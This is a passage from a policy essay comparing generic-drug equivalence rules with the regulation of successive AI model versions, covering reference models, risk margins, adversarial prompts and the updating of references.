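Comparing each new version with a fixed, fully assessed reference carries over well to AI models, because small differences add up in the same way for accuracy, blood levels and dangerous capabilities. So does setting a numerical margin in advance and making it narrower where errors do more harm. Regulators could also borrow the idea of testing what happens when users switch from one version to another. A company that has built software around one model might ask for evidence that the software still works after an update, even if the two versions have the same average score.

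The scientific basis of the generic-drug rule doesn't carry over so easily to AI models. Two generics contain the same molecule, and for most drugs the amount in the blood largely determines the effect, so blood levels come close to meeting the substitution condition. Benchmark scores have no comparable connection with harm. The closest equivalent to a generic is the same set of weights running on different hardware, where engineers can compare the outputs directly. A compressed copy is more like a biosimilar, and a newly trained model may have as little in common with its reference model as a new hip implant has with an old one.

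AI models also face people who look for their weaknesses. If a model gives dangerous help in response to one unusual prompt, attackers can find the prompt and share it, whereas patients don't try to reproduce a drug's one-in-a-million bad reaction. A rule based on average scores can therefore underestimate the harm from a rare difference, even when models behave the same way in tests as in use.

A fixed reference also becomes outdated faster in AI. The molecule in a brand-name drug can stay the same for decades, but a leading AI model may be outdated within a year. New tools and uses can also make an unchanged model more dangerous than it was when evaluators approved it. Regulators therefore need to let providers move to newer references, but each move can allow drift unless the new reference gets a full assessment. That assessment should cover whether the new model's risks are acceptable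 in themselves, as well as how they compare with those of the last model.
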